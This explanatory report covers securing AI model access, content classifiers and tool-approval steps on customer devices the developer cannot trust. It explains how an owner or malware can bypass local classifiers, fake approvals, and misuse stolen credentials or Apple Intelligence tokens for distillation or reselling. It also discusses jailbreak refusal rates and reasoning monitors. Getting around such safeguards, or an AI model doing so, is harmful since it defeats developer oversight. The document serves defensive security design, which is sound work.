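# Securing AI Model Access and Safety Checks When the User's Device Cannot Be Trusted

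## The problem and the security tools involved

When a customer uses an AI model remotely, the developer usually runs the model on servers it controls, and a program on the customer's phone, laptop or company machine sends requests to it. The developer has very little control over the customer's device but often leaves part of its security there, such as the key that proves an account is paid for, or a filter that checks text before it leaves the device. Tools for securing this arrangement include tamper-resistant chips, isolated regions inside processors, and protocols that let one machine check what another is running. Most of these tools are older than large language models. Their designers often had a different attacker in mind, and the protection changes when the developer does not trust the person holding the device.

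### A laptop app

A developer might serve a cloud model through a laptop app. The app holds a credential, a secret string that the server accepts as proof of a valid account. It also runs a content classifier, a small model that reads each prompt and blocks those that, for example, ask for help writing malware. The app asks the user for approval before any tool call, a step in which the model acts through another program, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The classifier, the approval step and the account's access rules form the safety layer, the set of checks outside the model.

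The laptop's owner can undo all of this with administrator rights and ordinary debugging software. The owner can read the credential from memory and use it in a different program, edit the app so that the classifier passes everything and the approval window never opens, or alter the app's outgoing traffic. The laptop is a host, which is a computer that carries a protected component's messages and is controlled by someone the developer does not trust. A protected component is the part of a machine whose secrets and code the host should be unable to read or change. The app as described has no protected component, so its checks work only if the owner does not tamper with them.

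### Why TLS does not help against the owner

The app encrypts its traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, which gives the two ends of a connection secret keys that nobody in between knows. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) distinguish three goals for such a channel. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading a message, data integrity means that the receiver gets what the sender sent, and peer entity authentication tells one end that the other is the party it intended to reach. Under *RFC 9846* (2026), the current TLS specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, the protocol's guarantees should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network.

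Rescorla and Korver assume that this attacker, though strong, has compromised neither computer. They call protection when one has been compromised "extraordinarily difficult", though they add that a good design can limit the damage. Arkko has since argued in a draft for the same standards body that a threat model that covers only communications is becoming outdated.

TLS protects data between the app and the server, but the laptop's owner controls the app's end. Prompts are unencrypted in the laptop's memory before TLS encrypts them, and so are the model's replies after TLS decrypts them. The owner can also make the laptop accept their own certificate and place a program between the app and the server that reads and rewrites traffic in both directions. If the app accepts only the developer's certificate, the owner can remove that check. The server's TLS connection remains valid throughout.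 Giving the app its own certificate adds little protection as long as the matching private key is in memory the owner can read.

### Who may be hostile

The owner is the hardest adversary, with physical possession, unlimited time and often a legitimate account. The standards literature does recognize the case. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, list among their uses a manufacturer who wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers who may include the customer. They also observe that physical possession opens up further attacks, so a checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one that somebody else owns. (Extracting keys from a chip by physical means has its own methods and costs.)

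Malware on an honest owner's laptop can have the same power over software as a dishonest owner. It can read memory and edit the app, but it cannot open the case, and the owner is on the developer's side. Requiring a button press before a chip signs anything is a real obstacle to malware, but not to an owner who is willing to press the button. The approval step matters mainly against malware, because an owner who turns off approval for deleting their own files mostly harms themselves, while malware that does so harms someone who wanted the protection.

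A relay is any intermediary service that passes messages between the device and the model, such as a company proxy or a reseller's gateway. It controls neither end of the connection, so encryption works well against it, provided the encrypted connection does not end at the relay. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes this protection in messaging apps, where users distrust the platform and it handles every message without being able to read any. The same encryption would keep a relay from reading a developer's messages, but it does not protect against a device owner who holds the keys at one end.

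Most published work on protected hardware assumes a customer who distrusts a service operator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual adversary as a dishonest operator or service provider who wants to cut corners. The roles are reversed on a customer's laptop, where the owner has the operator's control over the operating system and the developer is the remote party who wants assurance. Results about isolation from hostile software therefore carry over fairly well, but assumptions about physical security do not. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter physical attacks in data centers, and a customer's laptop has no such protection.

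### Hashes, tags, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one letter gives an unrelated one. If the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A hash alone does not show who computed it, so an attacker who changes a message can compute a new hash for it.

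A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k* that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) over the message *m* and sends both. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The message stays readable, but an attacker without *k* cannot make a valid tag for an altered version. The attacker can still record *m* and *t* and resend them later, and the tag will still be valid. Preventing this attack, called replay, requires something extra, such as a counter or a one-time number inside the message.

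A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer creates signatures with a private key, and anyone with only the public key can check them but not create them. With a MAC, either holder of *k* could have made the tag. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. Certificates form chains in which a manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for a single device. A server that already holds the root public key can check every link.

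All of this fails if the owner can read the secret key, so the key is kept in dedicated hardware. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and performs a few fixed operations with them. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many laptops serves this purpose. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that a TPM generates keys and signs with them, and is designed to keep the private keys inside the TPM. For the laptop app, that would stop the owner from copying the credential to another machine. It would not by itself stop an edited app on the same laptop from requesting signatures, since the chip cannot run the classifier or check what its signatures are used for.

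A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-isolated region that runs code which the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) should be unable to read or modify. Gloria Z describes two ways to build one. The processor can block access to certain areas of memory, or it can encrypt data on the way to the memory chips with keys that no software can access. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application in a region called an enclave, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. With either an enclave or a virtual machine, the host still supplies the network connection and processor time, and if the TEE uses memory encryption, the host can still observe the pattern of memory accesses.

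A TEE's measurement is the hash of the code loaded into it. Measured boot applies the same idea to a whole machine. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, startup code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. A TPM keeps the record in registers that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. Each addition replaces the old value *r* with H(*r* ‖ *h*), where H is the hash function, *h* is the hash of the next component and ‖ means "joined to", so the final value depends on every component and their order. Secure boot blocks code that lacks an approved signature, while measured boot only records what started.

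### One attestation exchange, step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant server check such a record. The attestation is a signed statement, traceable to a hardware maker or platform operator, about which key, device or code is at the other end of the connection. For example, if the developer moved the laptop's classifier into a TEE, the server could use attestation to check that it is communicating with that classifier.

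1. The server sends a nonce *N*, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
2. The code in the TEE creates a key pair for this session and keeps the private half inside. It computes *D* = H(*N* ‖ *K*), where *K* is the public half.
3. The platform puts *D* into a report, next to the classifier's measurement *M* and the version of the firmware that took the measurement.
4. The platform signs the report with an attestation key that ordinary software cannot use. The host carries the result to the server, and any change on the way breaks the signature.
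5. The server follows the certificate chain from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key. Without that chain, as Gloria Z puts it, the server would know only that *some* key had signed the hash.
6. The server compares *M* with the expected value, which the developer computed from its own release, and rejects firmware versions with known flaws.
7. The server recomputes *D* from its nonce and the key it has received. If the values match, it accepts the classifier's messages for this session only under *K*.

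In the standard terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the laptop is the attester, the signed report is evidence, the program that checks the report is the verifier, and the service that acts on the result is the relying party.

The nonce proves only that the platform signed the report after the server requested it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values inside may be much older. A measurement normally dates from when the code was loaded.

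Binding the evidence to the session, in steps 2 and 7, has turned out to be the fragile part. An IETF draft on use cases lists this binding and fresh evidence among the essential goals. If the binding fails, an owner could present genuine evidence from an untouched laptop over a connection that ends in an edited program. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the reverse case in the cloud an "endpoint-substitution relay". The attacker reads a client's plaintext and forwards the requests to the genuine service, so everything appears to work.

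Researchers disagree about how much binding is enough. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats designs that bind only a nonce as weak and designs that also bind session data, such as the server's certificate, as robust. Under its assumptions, an attacker would then need a leaked private key, and getting one would take a physical attack. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol models for attacks, to analyze seven ways of binding evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the keys. They report that all seven are insecure, including one that combines the client's nonce with the server's public key, which is close to the recipe in step 2. Much of the disagreement is about the private key. Sardar and colleagues allow for its leaking, and they point out that poor random numbers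 could expose it without anyone touching the hardware. They want attestation to take place after the handshake, with the evidence tied to a secret that both ends have computed for that connection.

Vendors have responded to the finding. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the public vulnerability entry that followed lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In September, Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. The draft is still a work in progress by the people who found the flaw, though a conference has accepted the underlying paper after peer review. The draft covers only the case where the server proves itself to the client. It does not directly apply to a laptop that must prove itself to a server, but it is still a good reason for caution about step 2.

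### Two limits on everything that follows

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code works well. A classifier that misses half of all harmful prompts still has a valid measurement. The measurement may also omit something important. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design, heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags and environment variables can change what a program does without changing its hash. On the laptop, if an unmeasured settings file holds the classifier's blocking threshold, the user could change the threshold without changing the measurement.

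Sasaki and colleagues stress that a genuine enclave can pass attestation even when a tampered application is calling it. The edited laptop app could give the classifier a pancake recipe, receive a verdict of "safe", and send the server a different prompt. *PRA-TLS* addresses this with a background program that measures the calling application at runtime and adds the result to the evidence. This program relies on the Linux kernel. The paper assumes that an attacker cannot modify the kernel after startup, and it excludes attacks through flaws in that trusted software. This assumption seems fair for malware that never reaches the kernel, but it is much stronger when the attacker is the device's owner, who has administrator rights and physical access.

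The other limit is that a host can always refuse to pass a message on, and cryptography cannot force it to. The laptop's owner can drop the classifier's report of a blocked prompt, or a command from the server to disable the app, and the server cannot distinguish this from a lost Wi-Fi signal. The practical response is to penalize missing messages. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the relying party by default does not consider a device compliant, and it grants access only after a positive result. They also describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that restarts a machine unless fresh attestation results keep arriving. The laptop's developer can do much the same by withholding the model's answer until a valid verdict on that exact prompt has reached the server. This works only for what the server has not yet sent. Once an answer is on the laptop, the server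 again depends on the host to honor a request to delete the answer or to ask before acting on it.

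## Deciding what to protect and where each check should run

The laptop's owner can edit anything in an ordinary app, so the developer has to decide how much to leave on the laptop before choosing a chip or a TEE. The answer depends on the asset, so it makes sense to consider each one separately.

1. List the assets, meaning anything the developer would lose if somebody copied, changed or bypassed it.
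2. For each asset, name the likely adversary and what that adversary controls: an account, the network, the operating system or the whole machine.
3. If the check that protects the asset can run on the developer's server, put it there.
4. If it cannot, write down why, and pick the location on the customer's side where the owner can interfere least.
5. For every check outside the server, decide in advance what the server will do when the result is missing.

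Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends also recording which party is responsible for releasing each asset. The guide is mainly for customers who run AI on their own equipment and want to protect their own systems, but it counts the model's provider among those at risk.

### Five assets and who would want them

Malware may target the credential in the laptop app to steal it from an honest owner, and the owner may also be tempted to share or sell it. A restricted model tier is a model or setting that the developer offers only to approved accounts. Its adversary is anyone who was denied approval or never applied.

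Messages need integrity protection because a relay could swap a prompt or an answer, and the device's owner might change a "blocked" verdict to "safe" on its way to the server. The safety layer faces customers who want the output it blocks, malware, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in web pages or documents steer the model toward a harmful tool call. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would mostly interest a competitor or a foreign government. In the laptop app, they never leave the developer's server.

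### What an account is worth in 2026

Some accounts now unlock abilities that developers withhold from everyone else. In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot for security professionals, along with baseline safeguards for all users (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, according to TestingCatalog, the company expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and required authentication for the higher tiers. Members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software without its source code.

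In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, and later to defenders in its Daybreak Blue program. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported the limit. Their information came from OpenAI, so the reports confirm the policy but don't show how well it works.

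OpenAI's test results suggest that access to Astra's abilities depends heavily on the account. OpenAI measured the model's ability to write exploits with Daybreak Blue access and notes that the default configuration is different. During a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine, the model found and used two more that nobody had reported. An unapproved customer appears to get the same model with some abilities blocked. If so, anyone who takes over an approved account gets those abilities too, and a weakly protected credential undermines the restricted tier.

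Ordinary accounts are also valuable in bulk. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

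Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it reports that the laboratories bought it through commercial proxy services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges across the three campaigns, which one busy programmer could produce, so a per-account usage limit would probably have caught little of the traffic.

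Anthropic made the attribution itself, citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It does not publish the records, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls that it already supported. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

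In these cases, as with the laptop app, the developer distrusts the account holder, so the evidence applies directly to the app. Tying the credential to one laptop would make it harder to copy, but a reseller could still keep a genuine laptop running and forward other people's prompts through it. The resellers Anthropic describes also used third-party cloud platforms and Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own programs call the model. Those routes may have no official app to check.

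### Four places to run a check

A check can run on the developer's server, in ordinary software on the device, in a protected component on the device, or in a TEE on a server that the customer owns. These locations differ in how much the machine's owner can interfere with the check.

| Location | Owner can read | Owner can change | Owner can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's server | The answers it sends back | Only their own requests | Nothing, if every route to the model passes through the check |
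| Ordinary software on the device | Everything, including keys | Everything | Everything |
| Protected component on the device | Whatever passes in and out unencrypted, but not its keys | Its inputs, and any setting outside the measurement | The whole component, unless the server demands its result |
| TEE on a customer's server | Unencrypted traffic, and the timing and volume of the rest, but not the keys or weights inside | Its inputs, and any setting outside the measurement | Updates and outgoing reports, but not a check that shares the TEE with the model |

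Protected hardware offers this much only while the owner cannot physically extract its secrets. Unlike a small protected component on a laptop, a TEE on a customer's server may have room for both the model and the classifier. If both run there, an owner who shuts down the TEE to escape the classifier also loses the model.

The laptop app's account rules and classifier can both move to the server. The owner can still type anything, but the server runs the classifier on each prompt before sending it to the model, however the owner has modified the app. The server also stores the restricted tier in its account records, which the laptop cannot edit.

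The developer might keep a second copy of the classifier on the laptop to warn honest users quickly, but the server should ignore that copy's results. A local copy also lets the laptop's owner test as many wordings as they like against it without the developer seeing any of them.

The credential cannot move in the same way, because it identifies something on the customer's side. The server can keep the list of what each credential permits, while the credential's private key goes into the laptop's secure element. The approval window also stays on the laptop, where the person is. The weights remain on the server unless a customer, such as a hospital, insists on running the model on its own premises, in which case the developer would have to consider a TEE on the customer's server.

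### The argument for the server

The server's main advantage is that it can refuse to run the model until a check has passed, and the laptop's owner has no copy of the model to run instead. A classifier on the laptop would lower the developer's computing bill and work just as well for honest customers, but it would fail against the customers it was meant to stop.

The server can also compare accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, point to distillation. A check on a single laptop would cover only the few prompts sent from it. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing also exposed DeepSeek's accounts, and no single device could have detected either pattern.

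Some checks need information that exists only where the model runs. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal calculations, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behavior. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. Even if the laptop could apply those refusals, the developer would have to send it the account's risk rating and trust the laptop's owner not to change the rating.

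Safeguards also need to be repaired quickly. OpenAI plans to investigate newly found ways to bypass Astra's safeguards around the clock. A fix on the server applies from the next request, but a device's owner can avoid a fix in the app by refusing to update it.

In March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its coding assistant, that accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's weights did not leak, but that the exposed code included important guardrails and instructions governing the product's behavior. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how data moves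 through the program and design inputs to suit it. Determined device owners could already have taken the installed program apart, so the leak mostly saved them time.

Server checks also make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI puts further classifiers around the model. The company also warns that its monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Customers may reasonably object that the server reads everything they type. Moving the checks to ordinary software on the laptop would answer the privacy objection, but anyone willing to edit the app could then bypass them.

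### When the server is not enough

Local tools are the most common exception. Claude Code, for example, can read files and run commands on the user's computer. Once a command reaches that computer, the server cannot stop it or be sure what it did, and an edited app can falsely report that the user approved it.

If an action by Astra looks suspicious, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding agent, Codex, to review the action before the task continues. When Astra is used through the API, the task stops instead. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but stopping is safer when OpenAI did not write the program calling the API and cannot know whether it would show the user a review request.

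Microsoft recommends placing a mediator between the model and its tools. The mediator is a program with fixed rules, not another model. It permits only listed actions, restricts their arguments and frequency, and releases a password or key only for a permitted action. Microsoft also advises a separate approval or a fail-safe for anything irreversible, because a listed action can still do harm.

Where the mediator runs can depend on who holds the credential for the tool. If the laptop app sends email through a company account, the developer's server can hold the mail credential and run the mediator, so an edited app cannot send email from that account without going through the mediator. Deleting a file on the laptop requires no credential from the developer, so the mediator has to check deletions locally. Microsoft's design mainly protects a customer from a model that somebody else has steered,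 so the laptop's owner wants the mediator to work. Ordinary software may be enough in that case, but malware that controls the laptop could edit it, which is a reason to protect the mediator and its credentials in hardware.

Microsoft points out that a disconnected machine receives no live detection, policy updates or revocation. It advises postponing risky operations unless the local hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence of its state. It also treats access as a lease that the machine renews with fresh evidence. For the laptop app, a 30-day lease would let an engineer work offline for a month, but it would also let a stolen laptop keep working for up to 30 days after the developer revoked its access. The protected component would have to measure the time itself, because the owner can set the laptop's clock.

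Storing the model on the device makes the same problem permanent, because the device produces the answers and the server cannot withhold them. The developer must then choose between ordinary software, which exposes the weights and the safety layer to the device's owner, and protected hardware large enough to hold both.

If a customer encrypts prompts so that the developer's staff cannot read them, an ordinary classifier on the server cannot read them either. The developer can check the text on the laptop before encryption, but this brings back all the problems of trusting the laptop's owner. Alternatively, it can decrypt the text only inside a TEE in its own data center and run both the classifier and the model there. The TEE then protects the customer from the developer, who operates the hardware, and the laptop's owner still cannot skip the check. However, the developer loses much of its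 ability to compare prompts across accounts, unless the code inside the TEE also makes that comparison.

### Identifying the app with software alone

A developer that runs its checks on the server may still want to know whether a request came from its own app, partly because the price can depend on the app. Anthropic sells Claude through flat-rate subscriptions, which cover Claude Code, and through an API that charges by use. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that other coding tools, including the open-source OpenCode, had been copying the labels that Claude Code attached to its requests. This let their users run automated work overnight on a subscription of up to $200 a month. One user estimated that a month of heavy use would have cost more than $1,000 through the API.

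Anthropic tightened its checks against such imitations. The filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company began to reverse those bans. OpenCode's makers quickly launched a $200 plan that reportedly used an enterprise API instead, and said they would work with OpenAI to support its subscriptions. The block therefore worked against a named product whose makers had a business to protect, but it would have put less pressure on an anonymous reseller who expects to lose accounts.

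In April, Anthropic also changed its commercial terms. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, although users could still pay separately to use Claude through them. In The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, explains that the subscriptions were not designed for such heavy use. Charging separately reduces the need to identify the app, because a customer who pays per request costs the developer little by using a different program. This approach helps only if the server can still identify which requests a subscription should cover.

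The leaked source revealed stronger measures. According to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a compiled part of the program used cryptography to show that requests came from a genuine copy. Kilo, which makes its own coding agent, describes the check only briefly and gives no evidence of how well it worked. The Hacker News describes code that added fake tool definitions to requests, so that a competitor training on the recorded traffic would learn from bad data. The leak made both measures easier to study.

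The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that a Reddit user found Claude Code had been checking for signs that someone using a proxy was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. It passed the result to Anthropic through tiny changes in the text sent with each prompt. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called it an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation, and said that the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the check. The Reddit user argued that a skilled attacker could easily avoid it, and called it a violation of trust in a program that has full access to users' files. Because the check relied mostly on secrecy, it offered little protection once someone had read the code.

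A secret in the app has the same basic weakness even if the cryptography is sound. Suppose every copy of the laptop app contains a key *k* and attaches the tag MAC(*k*, *m*) to each message *m*. A valid tag shows that the sender had access to *k*, but everybody who has installed the app has that access. The developer can hide *k* in complicated code, which makes it harder to find. If finding it takes an amount of work *E* and *n* people use the resulting imitation, the work per person is only *E*/*n*. A new key in the next release makes the attacker repeat the work, but the server has to accept the old key until honest customers have updated. A device owner who edits one part of the app may not need *k* at all if the rest of the app will tag whatever text that part supplies.

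Software identification still takes little work to add, and it can deter casual copiers and established companies. The server can treat a failed check as one sign of abuse, but Anthropic's mistaken bans are a good reason not to close accounts on that evidence alone. Putting a separate key inside each laptop's secure element would make attacks more work, because extracting a key would yield the identity of only one device, which the server could then revoke.

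## Proving to the server which device and app is asking

A key in a secure element helps the developer only if the server can verify that the key is there. Otherwise, the laptop's owner could create a key pair in ordinary software, send the server the public half and claim that a chip holds the private half. Enrolment is meant to prevent this. The device's hardware creates the key, the hardware's maker vouches for it, and the server then accepts that key for one account. Android and Apple devices have standard tools for this, so suppose the developer also sells the app for phones.

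### Enrolling a key

On Android, enrolment works roughly as A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation software, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describe it:

1. The user signs in, and the server sends the app a nonce, which Google calls a challenge.
2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware and asks for a new key pair. The private half stays in the hardware.
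3. The hardware issues a certificate for the public half. The certificate contains the challenge and a description of the key, the phone and the app, and the hardware signs it with a separate attestation key.
4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain above it, which ends at a root key belonging to Google.
5. The server checks every signature in the chain and compares the root with a copy it already holds. It also looks up each certificate in Google's public list of revoked keys.
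6. The server compares the description with its own policy, for example that the operating system is unmodified and that the developer signed the app.
7. If everything matches, the server stores the public key with the account.
8. For later requests, the hardware signs something fresh, such as a new challenge and a hash of the prompt, and the server checks the signature with the stored key.

The exchange resembles TEE attestation, but it produces a key that can last as long as the account. Google tells developers to run the checks on a server because a compromised phone could approve itself.

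Phones without attestation hardware produce the same kind of certificate, but it proves nothing because they sign it with a key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone can make one. An attacker can also add their own certificates to the end of a genuine chain. Google therefore advises developers to check the chain's root certificate and to trust only the description closest to it.

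Enrolling a device does not prove who is enrolling it. Someone with a stolen password could enrol their own genuine phone, so the server should require more than a password before accepting a new device.

### What each system proves

| System | Key | App | Operating system | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Secure hardware holds it, with stated limits on its use | Name, version and signing certificate, according to the operating system | Boot state, version and patch level when the phone created the key | No identity, but possibly that the key requires a fingerprint or button press |
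| Play Integrity | No key for later requests | Whether Google recognizes the app | Whether the phone meets one of three standards | Whether Google Play reports a license for the app |
| Apple's App Attest | The app created it on an Apple device | The app's registered ID | No report of its state | Nothing |
| OAuth draft | The app holds the private half | Whatever the attester checked | Whatever the attester checked | Nothing |

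According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, the operating system supplies the app's identity in the Android certificate. Google considers such software-reported facts trustworthy only if the phone has a locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and has verified the operating system at startup. An owner who has replaced the operating system could make it report any app name, so the server has to check the boot state before trusting the app's identity.

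The certificate also shows what kind of hardware holds the key. Google rates TEEs as highly resistant to remote attacks but only moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware. It rates StrongBox, Android's name for a key store in a secure element, as highly resistant to both. That makes StrongBox the better choice against an owner who can open the phone.

Android can restrict a key so that it signs only after a fingerprint or button press. It can also require the user to confirm the exact data before the key signs it, which would suit the app's approval step.

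The attestation certificate describes the phone as it was when it created the key. A phone that later misses a year of updates still has its original certificate, so the server needs to repeat the attestation from time to time. A-SIT Plus suggests combining this with a minimum app version, which also forces users to update.

Google's Play Integrity service does most of the checking for the developer. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three verdicts, which have had these meanings since May 2025:

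- The basic verdict means that the check took place on a physical Android device, even if the owner has unlocked the bootloader.
- The device verdict requires a locked bootloader and an operating system that Google has certified.
- The strong verdict also requires a security update within the last year for every part of the system.

These verdicts are simpler to use than certificates, but the developer has to accept Google's definitions and depend on its servers.

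App Attest is Apple's equivalent for apps on its own devices. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how an app creates a key and has it attested. The server extracts the public key and later uses it to check signed assertions at important moments, such as a premium download. Apple also allows an assertion with every request. The app supplies a hash for each assertion, and this hash could cover the prompt.

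A forum reply in Apple's *App Attest Validation & Request* lists the server's checks, which include the certificate chain, the challenge, the app's ID and a counter. According to Guardsquare (2025), an app security vendor, passing them means that an unmodified app created the key on a genuine Apple device. None of the listed checks covers the state of the operating system. Apple also offers a fraud-risk score, which the server can request using a receipt from the attestation.

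Google and Apple report device checks in different formats, which complicates any server that has to accept both. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a common format for passing on the results. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The app sends its evidence to a client attester, normally the app maker's own server. The attester checks the evidence and signs a statement containing the app's public key and an expiry time. The app then sends this statement to the model's server, along with a fresh signature from the matching private key.

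This could help a developer whose model is also available through a cloud platform, because the platform would only have to check the developer's statement. However, the proposal, still a draft in September 2026, does not specify what evidence the attester must collect or how the server comes to trust the attester. It also allows an app to act as its own attester, which would prove only possession of a key to a developer who distrusts the device's owner.

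The fresh signature covers the intended server, the time, a unique number and any challenge from the server. The server can catch replays by remembering each unique number until the signature is too old to accept. The standard signature does not cover the prompt, so the prompt needs its own protection.

### Genuine phones that answer for other machines

A genuine device can answer on behalf of another one, like the reseller's laptop that forwards other people's prompts. It can still enrol because everything it reports about itself is true. Google acknowledges that its basic verdict cannot guarantee that a phone is not acting as a proxy for a virtual one.

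A stricter verdict makes this harder, because the owner can no longer modify the operating system to fool the app. The owner could still have another machine operate the official app through its screen. That is slower and more expensive than copying a password, especially for resellers like those Anthropic described, who ran thousands of accounts. If the server allowed only one account per phone, they would need many phones.

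Enforcing that limit is difficult because Android tries to prevent apps from tracking phones. Newer phones receive a separate, short-lived attestation certificate for each app. The server should be able to notice several accounts enrolling with the same certificate, but only until the phone replaces it. Newer certificate chains can include the approximate number of certificates that Google has issued to the phone in the last 30 days. Google suggests treating a number far above average as a possible sign of abuse.

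### Apple's anonymous access tokens

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into Apple's devices, sends its more demanding requests to Apple's servers. Apple wants to accept only genuine devices, but it also promises not to learn which user sent which request. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, describe how it does this with two kinds of access token (credentials, unrelated to the units of text that models process):

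1. The device proves to an identity service that it is genuine Apple hardware running a proper operating system. The service issues a long-lived Token Granting Token, which lasted several days in the researchers' tests.
2. The device exchanges this token for a batch of One-Time Tokens, typically keeping about 50 in reserve. The service that issues them also enforces a daily limit.
3. The device spends a One-Time Token on each request.

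From the second step on, traffic goes through an outside company's relay, which hides the device's network address from Apple.

Apple uses blind signatures to avoid recognizing the Token Granting Token later. In a simplified version, the service has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private number *d*. The device wants a signature on a value *m*, so it picks a random number *r* and sends *m* · *r*^*e* mod *n*. The service raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*^*d* · *r* mod *n*. The device divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*, which the service has not seen. The service can later confirm that it signed the token but cannot tell when or for whom.

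Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether these tokens would work on a different Mac. They analyzed a Mac mini running macOS 26.0, decrypted its traffic, reverse-engineered the relevant system software and compared the results with Apple's documentation and published code. Both kinds of token were stored where ordinary programs could read them with the user's permission, and nothing tied the tokens to the Mac that had received them.

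In the main test, the researchers made so many requests from one Mac that Apple's services stopped serving it. When they gave it tokens from another Mac, it regained access immediately. In a separate test, they used up the stolen tokens' allowance, and the Mac the tokens came from showed that Apple Intelligence was unavailable.

The attacker needs malware on the victim's Mac but no administrator rights or special equipment. The victim also has to approve a permission request. Zhou and colleagues think most people would, because people on internet forums often advise it, but they did not test this on users. A victim cannot cancel stolen tokens and has to wait for them to expire.

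Apple confirmed the flaw, assigned it a public vulnerability number and paid a bounty. In macOS 26.2 it moved the tokens to storage that only programs with Apple's approval are supposed to read. The researchers reported that someone with deeper control of the machine could still get the tokens, and Apple was working on further patches when the paper came out in April 2026.

The victim in this study is an honest owner whose Mac has malware. A dishonest owner would click "Allow", and has more ways around Apple's fix than ordinary malware does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that someone could buy cheap Macs and resell Apple's service as a general-purpose language model. They did not build such a system, but it would be the same business as reselling access to Claude.

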